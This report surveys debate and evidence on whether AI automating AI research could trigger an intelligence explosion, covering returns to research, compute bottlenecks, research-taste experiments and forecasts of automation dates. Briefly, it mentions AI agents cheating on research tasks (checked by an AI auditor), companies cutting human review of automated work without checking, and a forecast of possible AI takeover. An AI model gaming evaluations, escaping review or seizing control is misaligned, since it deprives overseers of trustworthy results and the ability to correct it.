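A λ above 1 means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their combined speed. That seems doubtful for a workforce of millions, and both Tadepalli and Ord treat 1 as the maximum. With the same r but a λ of 0.7, research would take about 2.6 years to reach ten times the pace. That is still very fast, but it would give everyone else another year to react.

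r can't stay above 1 forever. A program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can only get twice as fast, and even the best possible neural network on today's chips would have some limit. Suppose r in the worked example is 1.2 for the first five doublings and 0.8 for the next five. The doubling time falls from 3 months to 1.9, then rises to 4.5. The thousandfold improvement takes about 28 months, slightly less than if r had been 1 throughout. So even a temporary explosion could change AI a great deal before it ended.

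Limits on computing power for experiments could also hold progress back much sooner than any limit on algorithms. The simple model leaves them out.

### Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano on a sudden take-off

Researchers argued about compounding long before they had estimates of r. In "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" (2013), Yudkowsky framed the question as one of returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more or better thinking an AI gains by using its thinking to improve itself. This concept is broader than r in the simple model, since a smarter researcher might find ideas that any number of ordinary ones would miss.

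Yudkowsky's main evidence came from human evolution. Our ancestors' brains improved greatly, and each improvement didn't seem to take far longer than the last, which suggests that returns to better minds don't diminish steeply. Those brains also didn't help design the next ones, whereas an AI could work on its own successor. The argument is suggestive, but it is hard to turn into a number for AI research because companies find improvements by a very different process.

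The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, also expected machines to greatly speed up growth. In "Economics of the Singularity" (2008), he suggested that the world economy, then doubling about every 15 years, might come to double in a week to a month. But he thought that most progress comes from many small innovations in many places, and he doubted that one project could improve itself fast enough to leave the rest of the world behind. His objection is mainly about where the acceleration happens, so it could be right even if r is well above 1.

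Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in "Takeoff speeds" (2018) that the acceleration would probably start gradually. He expected that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at improving AI, someone will build one that is somewhat worse but still useful, and companies will use it. He also thought the large gap between chimpanzees and humans was poor evidence for a sudden jump, because evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology.

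Christiano defined a slow take-off as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even in a slow take-off, the world economy would therefore grow far faster than it ever has.

Christiano seems to have been right that the process would start gradually, since AI companies have handed their research over to AI step by step. But this doesn't rule out explosive growth later. In the example with r = 1.2, the first few doublings get only slightly faster.

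Christiano's economic test might also give little warning. Cunningham and colleagues think it more likely that narrow abilities, such as optimising software and solving other problems with checkable answers, will accelerate before the broader abilities that matter to most of the economy. An AI company could then be well into an explosion before economic statistics changed much.

### Could early data show which curve AI is on?

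Genewein and colleagues describe several paths AI could follow. In exponential growth, the growth rate is constant, as when software doubles every three months. In hyperbolic growth, the rate itself rises as the system improves, which happens in the simple model when r is above 1. An S-shaped curve begins like either of these, then flattens as the system approaches a limit. Genewein and colleagues consider it plausible that recursive improvement fizzles out quickly, perhaps because nobody can build good enough evaluators, but also plausible that automated research more than makes up for problems getting harder.

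The growth of software efficiency doesn't by itself determine how fast capabilities grow. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, from better hardware, more spending on it and better algorithms. At that rate, capabilities would rise tenfold a year if they grow in proportion to effective compute, but only one step a year if each equal step takes ten times as much effective compute as the last.

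One proposal is to look for "recursive improvement scaling laws". Ordinary scaling laws let a company predict how well a large model will perform by training smaller ones. A scaling law for recursive improvement would let researchers predict from the early rounds how fast later rounds will go and where improvement will level off.

Such a law would be very useful, but early rounds may not contain enough information to find it. In the worked example, the first three doublings take about 8 months at r = 1.2, 9 at r = 1 and 11 at r = 0.8. Errors in measuring software efficiency could easily hide differences that small, and an S-shaped curve could match any of the three until it began to flatten. Experiments on small systems don't provide the missing information yet, because Weco's ignition test had too few runs to show whether an improved agent is better at making further improvements.

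Better data from AI companies would help more than further simulation. In Tadepalli's model, knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all five other inputs combined. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

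Researchers would also have to agree on what to measure. Ord points out that chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players, but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Similarly, a scaling law based on benchmark scores could show steady progress while one based on computing costs showed rapid growth for the same models.

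## Could computing power and slow experiments limit the speed-up?

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and the stock of chips doesn't grow when more researchers share it. Doubling the number of researchers may therefore not double the amount of research, contrary to the simple model of compounding. Researchers can't reliably predict from theory which changes to a training method will work, so a million AI researchers without spare chips would mostly produce untested proposals. By an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and experiments used the rest.

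Tom Davidson thinks a software intelligence explosion is plausible, but in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) he calls limited computing power the best objection to it. The objection is that a company could use its chips more efficiently for a while, but once it had optimised its experiments, new ideas would keep getting harder to find and would need more experiments than the chips could run.

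### Can more researchers make up for too few chips?

Economists often describe two inputs that partly replace each other with a constant-elasticity production function:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here F is research effort, K is research compute, L is labour (human or AI), and γ is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. At σ = 1 the exponents involve a division by zero, and the formula becomes F = K^γ × L^(1−γ).

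The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute. At σ = 0 it can't, just as extra drivers can't move more freight without extra trucks. Below 1, labour and compute are complements: extra labour helps, but a fixed stock of chips puts a ceiling on output. Above 1 they are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage. (Tadepalli's σ measured how easily one research task can replace another, so the two values aren't comparable.)

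Suppose that compute and labour have equal weights and that both start at 1, so output is also 1. Labour then rises while compute stays fixed:

| σ | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with a million times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100) ≈ 2 | 2 |
| 1 | √100 = 10 | 1,000 |
| 2 | (0.5 + 0.5 × √100)² ≈ 30 | about 250,000 |

The top row uses the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law. The middle row is the case Cotra assumed when estimating that nine times the labour triples software progress.

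With equal weights and σ below 1, the ceiling is 2^(σ/(1−σ)). Davidson reports that estimates of σ from other parts of the economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would limit AI research to between 2 and 100 times its present speed. Epoch AI has argued against an explosion using a figure of 0.7 for American manufacturing, which gives a ceiling of about 6. The ceiling is very sensitive to σ in this range, rising from 32 at 0.83 to about 1,000 at 0.91.

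### Two answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research itself. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, a period in which computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. For every 1% fall in the price of compute relative to labour, the companies' compute per employee rose by about 2.6%. That gives a σ of 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

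They then measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, since larger models may need larger experiments. This time they estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ near zero would make labour and experiments almost perfect complements.

The same history can produce both answers, as in this invented example. Suppose the price of computing halves, pay stays the same, and a company quadruples its research compute per employee. The relative price has changed by a factor of two and the relative quantity by a factor of four, so σ is 2. But suppose the company's biggest training run has also become four times as large. A near-frontier experiment now needs four times the computing at half the price, so it costs twice as much. The company still runs as many of these experiments per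 employee as before, so it hasn't shifted towards labour at all, and σ is 0.

Which version is right depends on whether experiments must grow with the frontier model to remain useful. Whitfill and Wu have better data for the first version. However, σ changed a great deal when they added the size of training runs to the calculation, which shouldn't have happened if that version were correct.

The data behind the second version have a serious flaw. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. They acknowledge that this practically fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance. The first version is also fragile. When they priced compute differently, σ fell from above 1 to 0.89, though they call the results qualitatively similar. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now describe the findings as inconclusive.

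### Davidson's case against an early bottleneck

Davidson expects σ to be higher in AI research than in manufacturing, partly because AI researchers, unlike a washing-machine factory, can use abundant thinking to run smaller experiments and extrapolate, design each experiment better, stop failing runs early, and optimise all the code involved. The estimates from manufacturing also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone in the field were as good as the best employee instead of the median one.

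Davidson also argues that research needs experiments, not computing power as such. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can reply that only near-frontier experiments count, and that the computing power each one needs grows as fast as the frontier. Davidson answers that the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, because training runs have grown faster than the total supply of chips, yet algorithms have kept improving. This is good evidence that researchers can learn from experiments well below the frontier, but weaker evidence that progress would continue with a fixed supply of chips, since the total computing power available for such experiments grew enormously over the same decade.

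The point about efficiency matters even if σ is 1 and there is no ceiling. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research effort. Doubling labour alone then raises effort by only 26%, and the returns to software research, r, shrink to a third of their measured value. Their central estimate for language models would fall from 1.89 to 0.63, well below the threshold for acceleration. But if better software also doubles the number of useful experiments, both inputs double and r recovers its full value. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether an experiment on a model of fixed ability stays informative as the frontier advances.

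Davidson's best guess is that σ lies between 0.83 and 1, so compute would hardly slow the early stages of an explosion but could well stop the later ones. He estimated a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. His argument relies partly on intuition. He rejects lower values of σ because the ceilings they imply seem too low to believe.

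Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, draws on METR's assessment of Anthropic to argue that AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without running into a compute bottleneck, which rules out the strongest versions of the objection that compute will limit the speed-up. METR also saw no clear bottleneck in the near term. Davidson still thinks one could appear later, and he changed his view on this point only slightly.

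A rough calculation suggests he is right to be cautious. Suppose Anthropic's AI gives its staff a twelvefold uplift, as they informally report, and that labour and compute have equal weights. If software progress has tripled as a result, σ is about 0.84 and the ceiling is about 40 times the old pace. If it has only doubled, σ is about 0.55 and the ceiling is 2.3 times the old pace, barely above the present speed. A smaller true uplift would raise both values of σ. Current data are therefore consistent with a bottleneck that is very near or a long way off.

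### What have experiments shown?

Ho and Whitfill argue that more analysis of historical data won't settle the question, and that researchers would learn more from direct experiments. One would give research teams random compute budgets and measure how much each team discovered. Another would test how reliably methods found in small training runs work in large ones. The second would be difficult because testing a method at frontier scale takes a frontier-sized budget, which very few organisations have.

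In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed experiments with randomised budgets among the evidence they would like from AI companies. They suggest using AI agents in place of human teams to save money. It would be even cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how much compute better research taste can save. Either a model or a human expert designed experiments for eight AI research problems, and the same coding agent ran them all on one chip with a budget of 40 hours. The best human expert needed 2.3 times as much compute as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

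This advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If it carried over to frontier research, it would be a strong reply to the compute objection, since doubling taste helps as much as halving the time each experiment takes. But models' final scores with the whole budget, relative to the experts', have doubled only every 14.6 months, so models have become much quicker at reaching a good result but have improved more slowly at going beyond it. Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model examine 540 of the submissions for new ideas, and it found none with a component that wasn't already in the literature.

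They also directly tested whether more thinking can replace chips. They made Claude Opus 5.0 keep reasoning during each experiment until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. It became 1.38 times as compute-efficient at 53% higher cost, though the margin of error includes no efficiency gain. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), agents that trained other models used between 1.8 and 9.2 times as many tokens as a baseline. The extra tokens helped on easier benchmarks, but on competition mathematics, about 14 million of them yielded one more correct answer. The agents mostly used the extra tokens to refine their initial strategy.

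More compute doesn't always help. In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents typically stopped improving their results after about nine hours and spent much of the remaining budget on retries, debugging and similar experiments. Newer models seem to make better use of long runs. In TasteVal, 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's runs were still improving after 30 hours of chip time, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. A better agent could therefore benefit from more chips, even if it needs fewer for any particular result.

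None of these experiments measures σ. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found that, even with the agent and model held fixed, runs that used more of their compute budget scored higher, with a correlation of 0.55. But this may be because an agent whose search is going well carries on for longer. Randomising budgets would avoid this problem. *RSIGym* (2026) provides a test environment that counts data generation, training and evaluation towards an agent's total budget, and lets researchers change that budget while keeping everything else the same. They could use it to measure how much an agent's discoveries depend on compute, although not at frontier scale.

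### Do better algorithms need bigger training runs?

A fixed supply of chips could slow progress even if researchers could test every idea with little computing power, because some algorithms help much more in large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern features from a small model and measured how much more computing power it then needed. After adding other studies' estimates for the features they didn't test, they found a total gain of less than 100-fold.

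Scale appears to explain most of the difference. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, the older networks that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformers were about 8 times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a better one. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, they estimated that switching from LSTMs to transformers improved efficiency about 350-fold. A better balance between model size and data contributed another factor of 3.7, and changes that help equally at all scales contributed a factor of only 2.6. The total gain was about 3,360-fold, and the first two changes, whose benefits depend on scale, accounted for 88% of it in logarithmic terms.

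If companies stopped getting more chips, they would keep the software gains they had already made, and a new discovery as good as the transformer would help immediately on today's chips. The 88% figure therefore doesn't mean that that share of software progress would disappear. But existing methods would stop becoming more valuable each year through larger training runs. Historical estimates of software progress, and therefore of r, include some of that increase in value.

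Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability is T × min(A, T), where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A further, to 1,000, adds nothing, because the training runs are too small to use the better algorithms.

Fixed chips would also make algorithms that work best at scale harder to find, because a company could run few large tests.

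The results are suggestive, but they rely on a very long extrapolation from networks with at most 29 million parameters. Small errors in estimating how fast the LSTMs improved with size would change the totals a lot. The study also stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the progress since then. Davidson considers the question open.

### Time, data, review and taste

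More chips let a team run more experiments at once, but if each experiment depends on the result of the last, ten five-day experiments still take 50 days. Ho and Whitfill point out that even an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers couldn't make unlimited progress in five minutes. More efficient training or faster chips would shorten each experiment, and researchers can skip experiments whose results they can predict. When predicting scores on TasteVal's experiments, models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction.

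Data could become another bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress is progress in data, such as better filtering and practice tasks. Cleaning up pretraining data probably brings a one-off gain, but AI can help to make new practice tasks indefinitely. Forethought replies that software progress includes needing less data for the same ability, so an explosion wouldn't depend on an ever-growing supply. That is true by definition, but it doesn't show that researchers can keep finding such improvements. A model that learns from few examples would ease the bottleneck most. It might also need good simulations or wide deployment to learn skills that depend on slow feedback from the world, such as running a company.

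Human review slows a company only until the company automates it, which needn't mean replacing people completely. In TasteVal, an AI auditor checked each run for cheating, and people then confirmed every case it flagged. This saves a lot of reading, but it works only if the auditor misses few cases. Companies can safely reduce the delay from human review when they have good evidence of how often their automated reviewers fail, but they could also reduce it unsafely by just not checking.

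AI models' research taste remains uneven. The strongest human experts in TasteVal first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake luck for progress. Companies could probably train a model to measure this variation too. Training a model to choose which problems are worth solving seems harder, because the feedback may take months. TasteVal doesn't test that skill.

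Clear scores also make it easier to exercise taste. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, the models' compute advantage roughly halved, although four tasks are too few to be sure. Better ways of measuring progress during a project would therefore help models as well as people.

### What if the supply of chips keeps growing?

The supply of chips won't stay fixed. Epoch AI estimated earlier in 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity was growing about 3.3-fold a year, or doubling every seven months. Cunningham and colleagues use this estimate.

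A compute bottleneck would therefore limit research to the pace of chip supply rather than stop it. In the example with σ = 0.5, unlimited labour gives research effort equal to twice the available compute, so if compute grows 3.3-fold a year, research effort does too. Progress could remain very fast, but AI researchers could not speed it up further without also speeding up the supply of chips.

Better models might increase the supply of computing power by bringing in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop is already operating at individual companies. The loop also depends on land, electricity and local consent. They cite a report that opposition from residents led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

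AI could also improve the chips it runs on. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, add two feedback loops to the one in software: AI that designs better chips, and AI that helps manufacture more of them. The design loop has begun in a small way, with AI improving parts of chips that engineers had largely designed. Google has used AlphaChip to lay out parts of several generations of its AI chips, and AlphaEvolve to simplify some of their circuits.

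Suppose a new chip takes three years, two for design and one for manufacturing and installation. If AI cut the design work to a month, the chip would arrive in 13 months instead of 36. Even instant design would leave a year's wait, and the company would need factory capacity to make the chips in large numbers. A better design can increase the computing power an existing factory produces, since each chip does more. But building another factory takes years, so the manufacturing loop would probably be the last to speed up.

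## When do forecasters expect full automation, and what do they expect after it?

Forecasts for the full automation of AI research range from 2027 to well into the 2030s. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) is at the early end, forecasting that it will probably happen in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. The forecasters work at the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit that publishes some of the most detailed forecasts in the field. Even people who accept an early date disagree about what would come next, and there is much less data on that question.

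### Turning a trend into a date

The simplest forecasts extend METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. This takes two numbers: how fast the horizon doubles, and how long it must be before models can replace researchers. Nobody knows the second. Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project after leaving OpenAI, wonders in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) whether one month would be enough (at 80% reliability) or whether it would take 100 years. Starting from a horizon of one working week in November 2026, the dates come out as follows:

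| Horizon needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 |
| One working year | Mid-2028 | Early 2030 |
| 100 working years | Mid-2030 | Early 2034 |

These dates assume a constant doubling time. If each doubling is easier than the last, the dates are much earlier. A model that can do tasks of any length has an infinite horizon, so some forecasters think the doublings must eventually get easier. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing this one assumption could move the AI Futures Project's date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

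Other forecasts extrapolate from the share of work that AI leads. Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's research and development work in February 2026 and 26% in August. An S-shaped curve through those two points, taking the first as 1%, reaches 99% in about June 2027. But a person still supervises the work Claude leads, and Anthropic had recorded no fully autonomous work, so there is no data on the last step, to full automation. The curve also assumes that the hardest tasks will follow the same trend as the easy ones.

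The AI Futures Project now gives most weight to coding uplift. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its August forecast, includes a simple version in which the uplift u, minus one, grows exponentially:

u = 1 + (u₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Kokotajlo's median inputs were a current uplift u₀ of 2x, a doubling time d of five months, and 20x as the uplift at which AI could replace every human coder. The doubling time applies to the uplift minus 1, which would take about 21 months to grow from 1 to 19, reaching the threshold in May 2028. Starting from the 4x that Anthropic's staff reported would make the date about eight months earlier.

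Simulation models are designed to include what these trends leave out, such as a slowdown in chip supply or the effect of automation on progress itself. But they need many more inputs, some of which are guesses.

Experts can take every factor into account, but their answers depend heavily on the question. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every possible task, but 2116 for machines being able to take over every occupation. The first milestone seems to imply the second, so many respondents probably hadn't thought the question through.

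### How the AI Futures model works

The model follows a leading AI company through a series of milestones:

| Milestone | Rough meaning |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | The company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI |
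| Superintelligent AI researcher | Its lead over the company's best human researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median one |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | It is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | Its lead over the best people is twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The simulation turns automation into a progress multiplier in a loop:

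1. The AI's current ability determines how much coding it can do and how good its research taste is.
2. Human and AI coding, together with the available chips, determine how many experiments the company can run.
3. Research taste determines how much the company gains from each experiment.
4. The resulting research effort makes software more efficient, with diminishing returns.
5. Better software and more training compute produce a more capable AI, and the loop starts again.

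Suppose AI coding doubles the number of experiments and better research taste makes each one three times as valuable. Research effort is then six times as high, and software progress is at first six times as fast. If software and computing power had contributed equally before, overall progress is (6 + 1)/2 = 3.5 times as fast.

Faster coding helps less and less because the company runs short of chips for experiments. What happens after full automation therefore depends mostly on whether research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. With Eli Lifland's median inputs from December 2025, it doesn't. If only taste improved, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last, whereas in the project's older model each took about 30% less time. If the first doubling took three months, ten would take under ten months in the older model and about six and a half years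 in the newer one. However, the doublings got shorter in 38% of the newer model's simulations. The full model also adds new chips, which speed up research.

The August version added a delay because a company has to retrain a model before benefiting from a better algorithm. The delay makes very fast take-offs less likely.

### From "AI 2027" to the November update

The project became well known for Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, in which AI takes over coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. The team thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their median dates were later. Readers nonetheless often took the story as a prediction for 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a team member, suggests reading it as a scenario faster than about 80% of the possibilities.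 According to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing.

The published dates moved later and then earlier again. They refer to different milestones, so only some of them are directly comparable.

| Published | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland's median for a superhuman coder (a somewhat stronger version of the automated coder) is 2030 |
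| December 2025 | The new model with Lifland's inputs gives December 2031 for a superhuman coder; Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder is late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder is mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

The forecast moved to later dates in December 2025 mostly because of fixes to the model. With median inputs, the new version's date for a superhuman coder was up to five years later than the old one's. About two of those years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The old model had effectively left out the growing difficulty of finding improvements, and a bug had exaggerated the help from early AI. New estimates of how time horizons grow,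 slower growth in chips and staff, and a limit on experiments added roughly a year each.

By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for an automated coder earlier by about a year and a half, and Lifland had moved his by a similar amount, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

The team also checked the scenario against events. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August the figure was 70–90%. Uplift from AI assistance was much further behind its predicted level than the other measures, partly because the team had lowered its estimate of uplift at the start of the scenario.

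Three months later, that assessment reversed. Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Even Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in August, had implied less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. The team names the METR report as the biggest reason for its new dates.

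It then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7x | February 2027 |
| Recent gains in research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's automation shares | Late 2027 |
| Staff reports of labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

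The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods rely on data from one company. The February date is the hardest to trust. The team got it by keeping only the simulations in which automation was already unusually powerful and running them forward. If the model is wrong about how automation works, those simulations may match the 1.7x for the wrong reasons. The team tried to explain the model's error but reached no strong conclusion. The date also moves later if the simulations have to match an estimate of 1.2x for May 2026 as well.

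The research taste estimate depends on progress continuing at its recent pace but not on further acceleration, so it would still hold if the feedback were weaker than the team thinks. However, METR itself wasn't sure how much of the recent pace reflected broad ability.

### Objections to the new dates

Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings but changed his mind within weeks. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) notes that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause but didn't rule out faster growth in compute for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. One model implies that if experiment compute had grown at twice its usual rate, this alone would have made progress 1.24 times as fast.

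He also doubts the uplift reported by Anthropic's staff, which reached 12x in an informal poll in October. In the same model, even a true serial uplift of 7x would imply that Anthropic would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers than give up frontier AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team, or 30% of its compute, to keep frontier AI rather than go back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this into an uplift of about 1.3x. He expects AI's total contribution to be somewhat higher, because GPT-5.2 was already useful. But the gap between 1.3x and 12x is so large that forecasts based on staff reports deserve little weight until someone explains it.

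Google DeepMind's progress is further evidence against the early dates. Its newest Gemini models have caught up with the public models of OpenAI and Anthropic, although its reported automation looks more like OpenAI's than like what METR describes at Anthropic. This would be surprising if AI assistance were already the main factor in which company leads.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, but not far below. Unless there is a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one had arrived by the end of 2028. He also thinks some people are overreacting. Paul Christiano, who in 2018 argued for a gradual take-off, now expects very rapid progress soon, with a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months.

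### What researchers and forecasters said when asked

The AI Futures team is well informed but not typical, because it has thought about these questions for years. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed a broader group in August and September 2025. Of the 182 researchers they invited, 25 agreed: seven from frontier companies, four who used to work at one, nine academics, three from elsewhere in industry and two from non-profits.

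Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but participants in 16 interviews doubted that growth would be explosive, usually because of technical limits. Limited compute came up in 11 interviews and limited data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished between carrying out experiments and having good ideas, and they often expected the ideas to be harder to automate.

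Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often saw major obstacles. To explain the difference, company researchers said they had watched past objections fail up close, and academics pointed out that companies depend on investors and have reasons to exaggerate. A PhD student said that raising the subject in academia risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot", so some academics may have agreed with the company researchers but kept quiet.

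The interviews are better evidence of people's reasons than of how common each view is. Seven participants came from a search for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and ten came through personal networks or recommendations. The interviewers also gave participants a loose definition of an automated research system, as one able to "meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models", which today's coding agents already do. They avoided a stricter definition, that AI could replace any remote research worker, so as not to lead people.

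METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed eight experts with experience in AI research or forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the probability that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median estimate was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

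The newer *Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) should eventually give better answers than a pilot with 18 people. It includes highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at frontier companies and policy experts, and reports each group's views separately. It is designed to follow the same kind of panel over time, so it can also show whether experts change their minds after results like METR's.

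### Automation by a date, and acceleration after it

A forecast of an intelligence explosion combines two chances:

P(automation by a date, then rapid acceleration) = P(automation by that date) × P(rapid acceleration, given automation)

Two forecasters can give the same probability of an intelligence explosion while disagreeing about when automation will arrive and what will follow it. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance of full automation by 2030, and a 20% chance of an explosion if automation happens, arrives at a combined probability of 16%. A forecaster who reverses those two numbers also arrives at 16%. The first should expect automated research without an explosion, while the second should be alarmed as soon as automation looks near.

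METR's pilot tried to isolate the second probability by asking people to suppose that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median probability of a threefold acceleration rose from 8% to 18%, while the experts' barely moved, from 20% to 20.5%. This removed most of the disagreement between the groups, but both still thought the acceleration unlikely. The experts thought it more likely than not if a panel of their peers agreed that AI could replace human researchers, though some superforecasters were still much more sceptical.

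The groups still disagreed widely about how an acceleration would affect the world. The superforecasters gave extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, less than a 0.5% chance each, while the experts gave each more than 18%. They disagreed even when assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The experts tended to assume that such progress meant AI as capable as people at almost everything, while the superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to slow its effects.

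Chan and colleagues estimate that it would take about 1.5 years after full automation to reach ten times today's pace, so their estimate applies only to the second probability.

The AI Futures Project's November forecast gives a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. Suppose the chance is 50%, the middle of that range, and the chance of a superhuman AI researcher by then is 70%. If the researcher has to come first and does arrive before 2028, the chance that the broader system also arrives by then is 50/70, or about 71%, even though the researcher might not arrive until autumn 2027.

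Tadepalli points out that people who expect superintelligence to take much longer usually dispute this second step. An AI that excels at AI research might still lack the data to excel in other fields, such as law or medicine. Tadepalli finds this kind of bottleneck plausible but hasn't thought about it enough to reach a view. He says more firmly that METR's report covers only the automation of AI research, so it offers no evidence on what follows. The AI Futures Project's model doesn't resolve the question either, because its December 2025 version translated research ability into general ability only very roughly.

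### Lambert, Narayanan and Kapoor, and LeCun

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open language models, accepts that models help to build their successors but calls the process "lossy". AI automates only the parts of research with clear scores. Adding more agents brings diminishing returns, because they repeat one another's work and someone has to combine the results. Teams also compete for chips, which managers allocate partly through office politics. If each of these three limits let through 70% of the gain, about 34% of the original improvement would reach the next model. Lambert therefore expects models to keep improving quickly without a sudden take-off.

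His description of the losses fits the evidence well. Anthropic's staff report a twelvefold uplift, but its models improve about twice as fast, so either most of the gain is lost or the staff overestimate it. If METR is right about the cause of the faster improvement, though, a loop can lose most of its gains and still double the pace of progress. Whether the losses will prevent a take-off depends on whether they shrink as agents improve, and there is little data on that yet.

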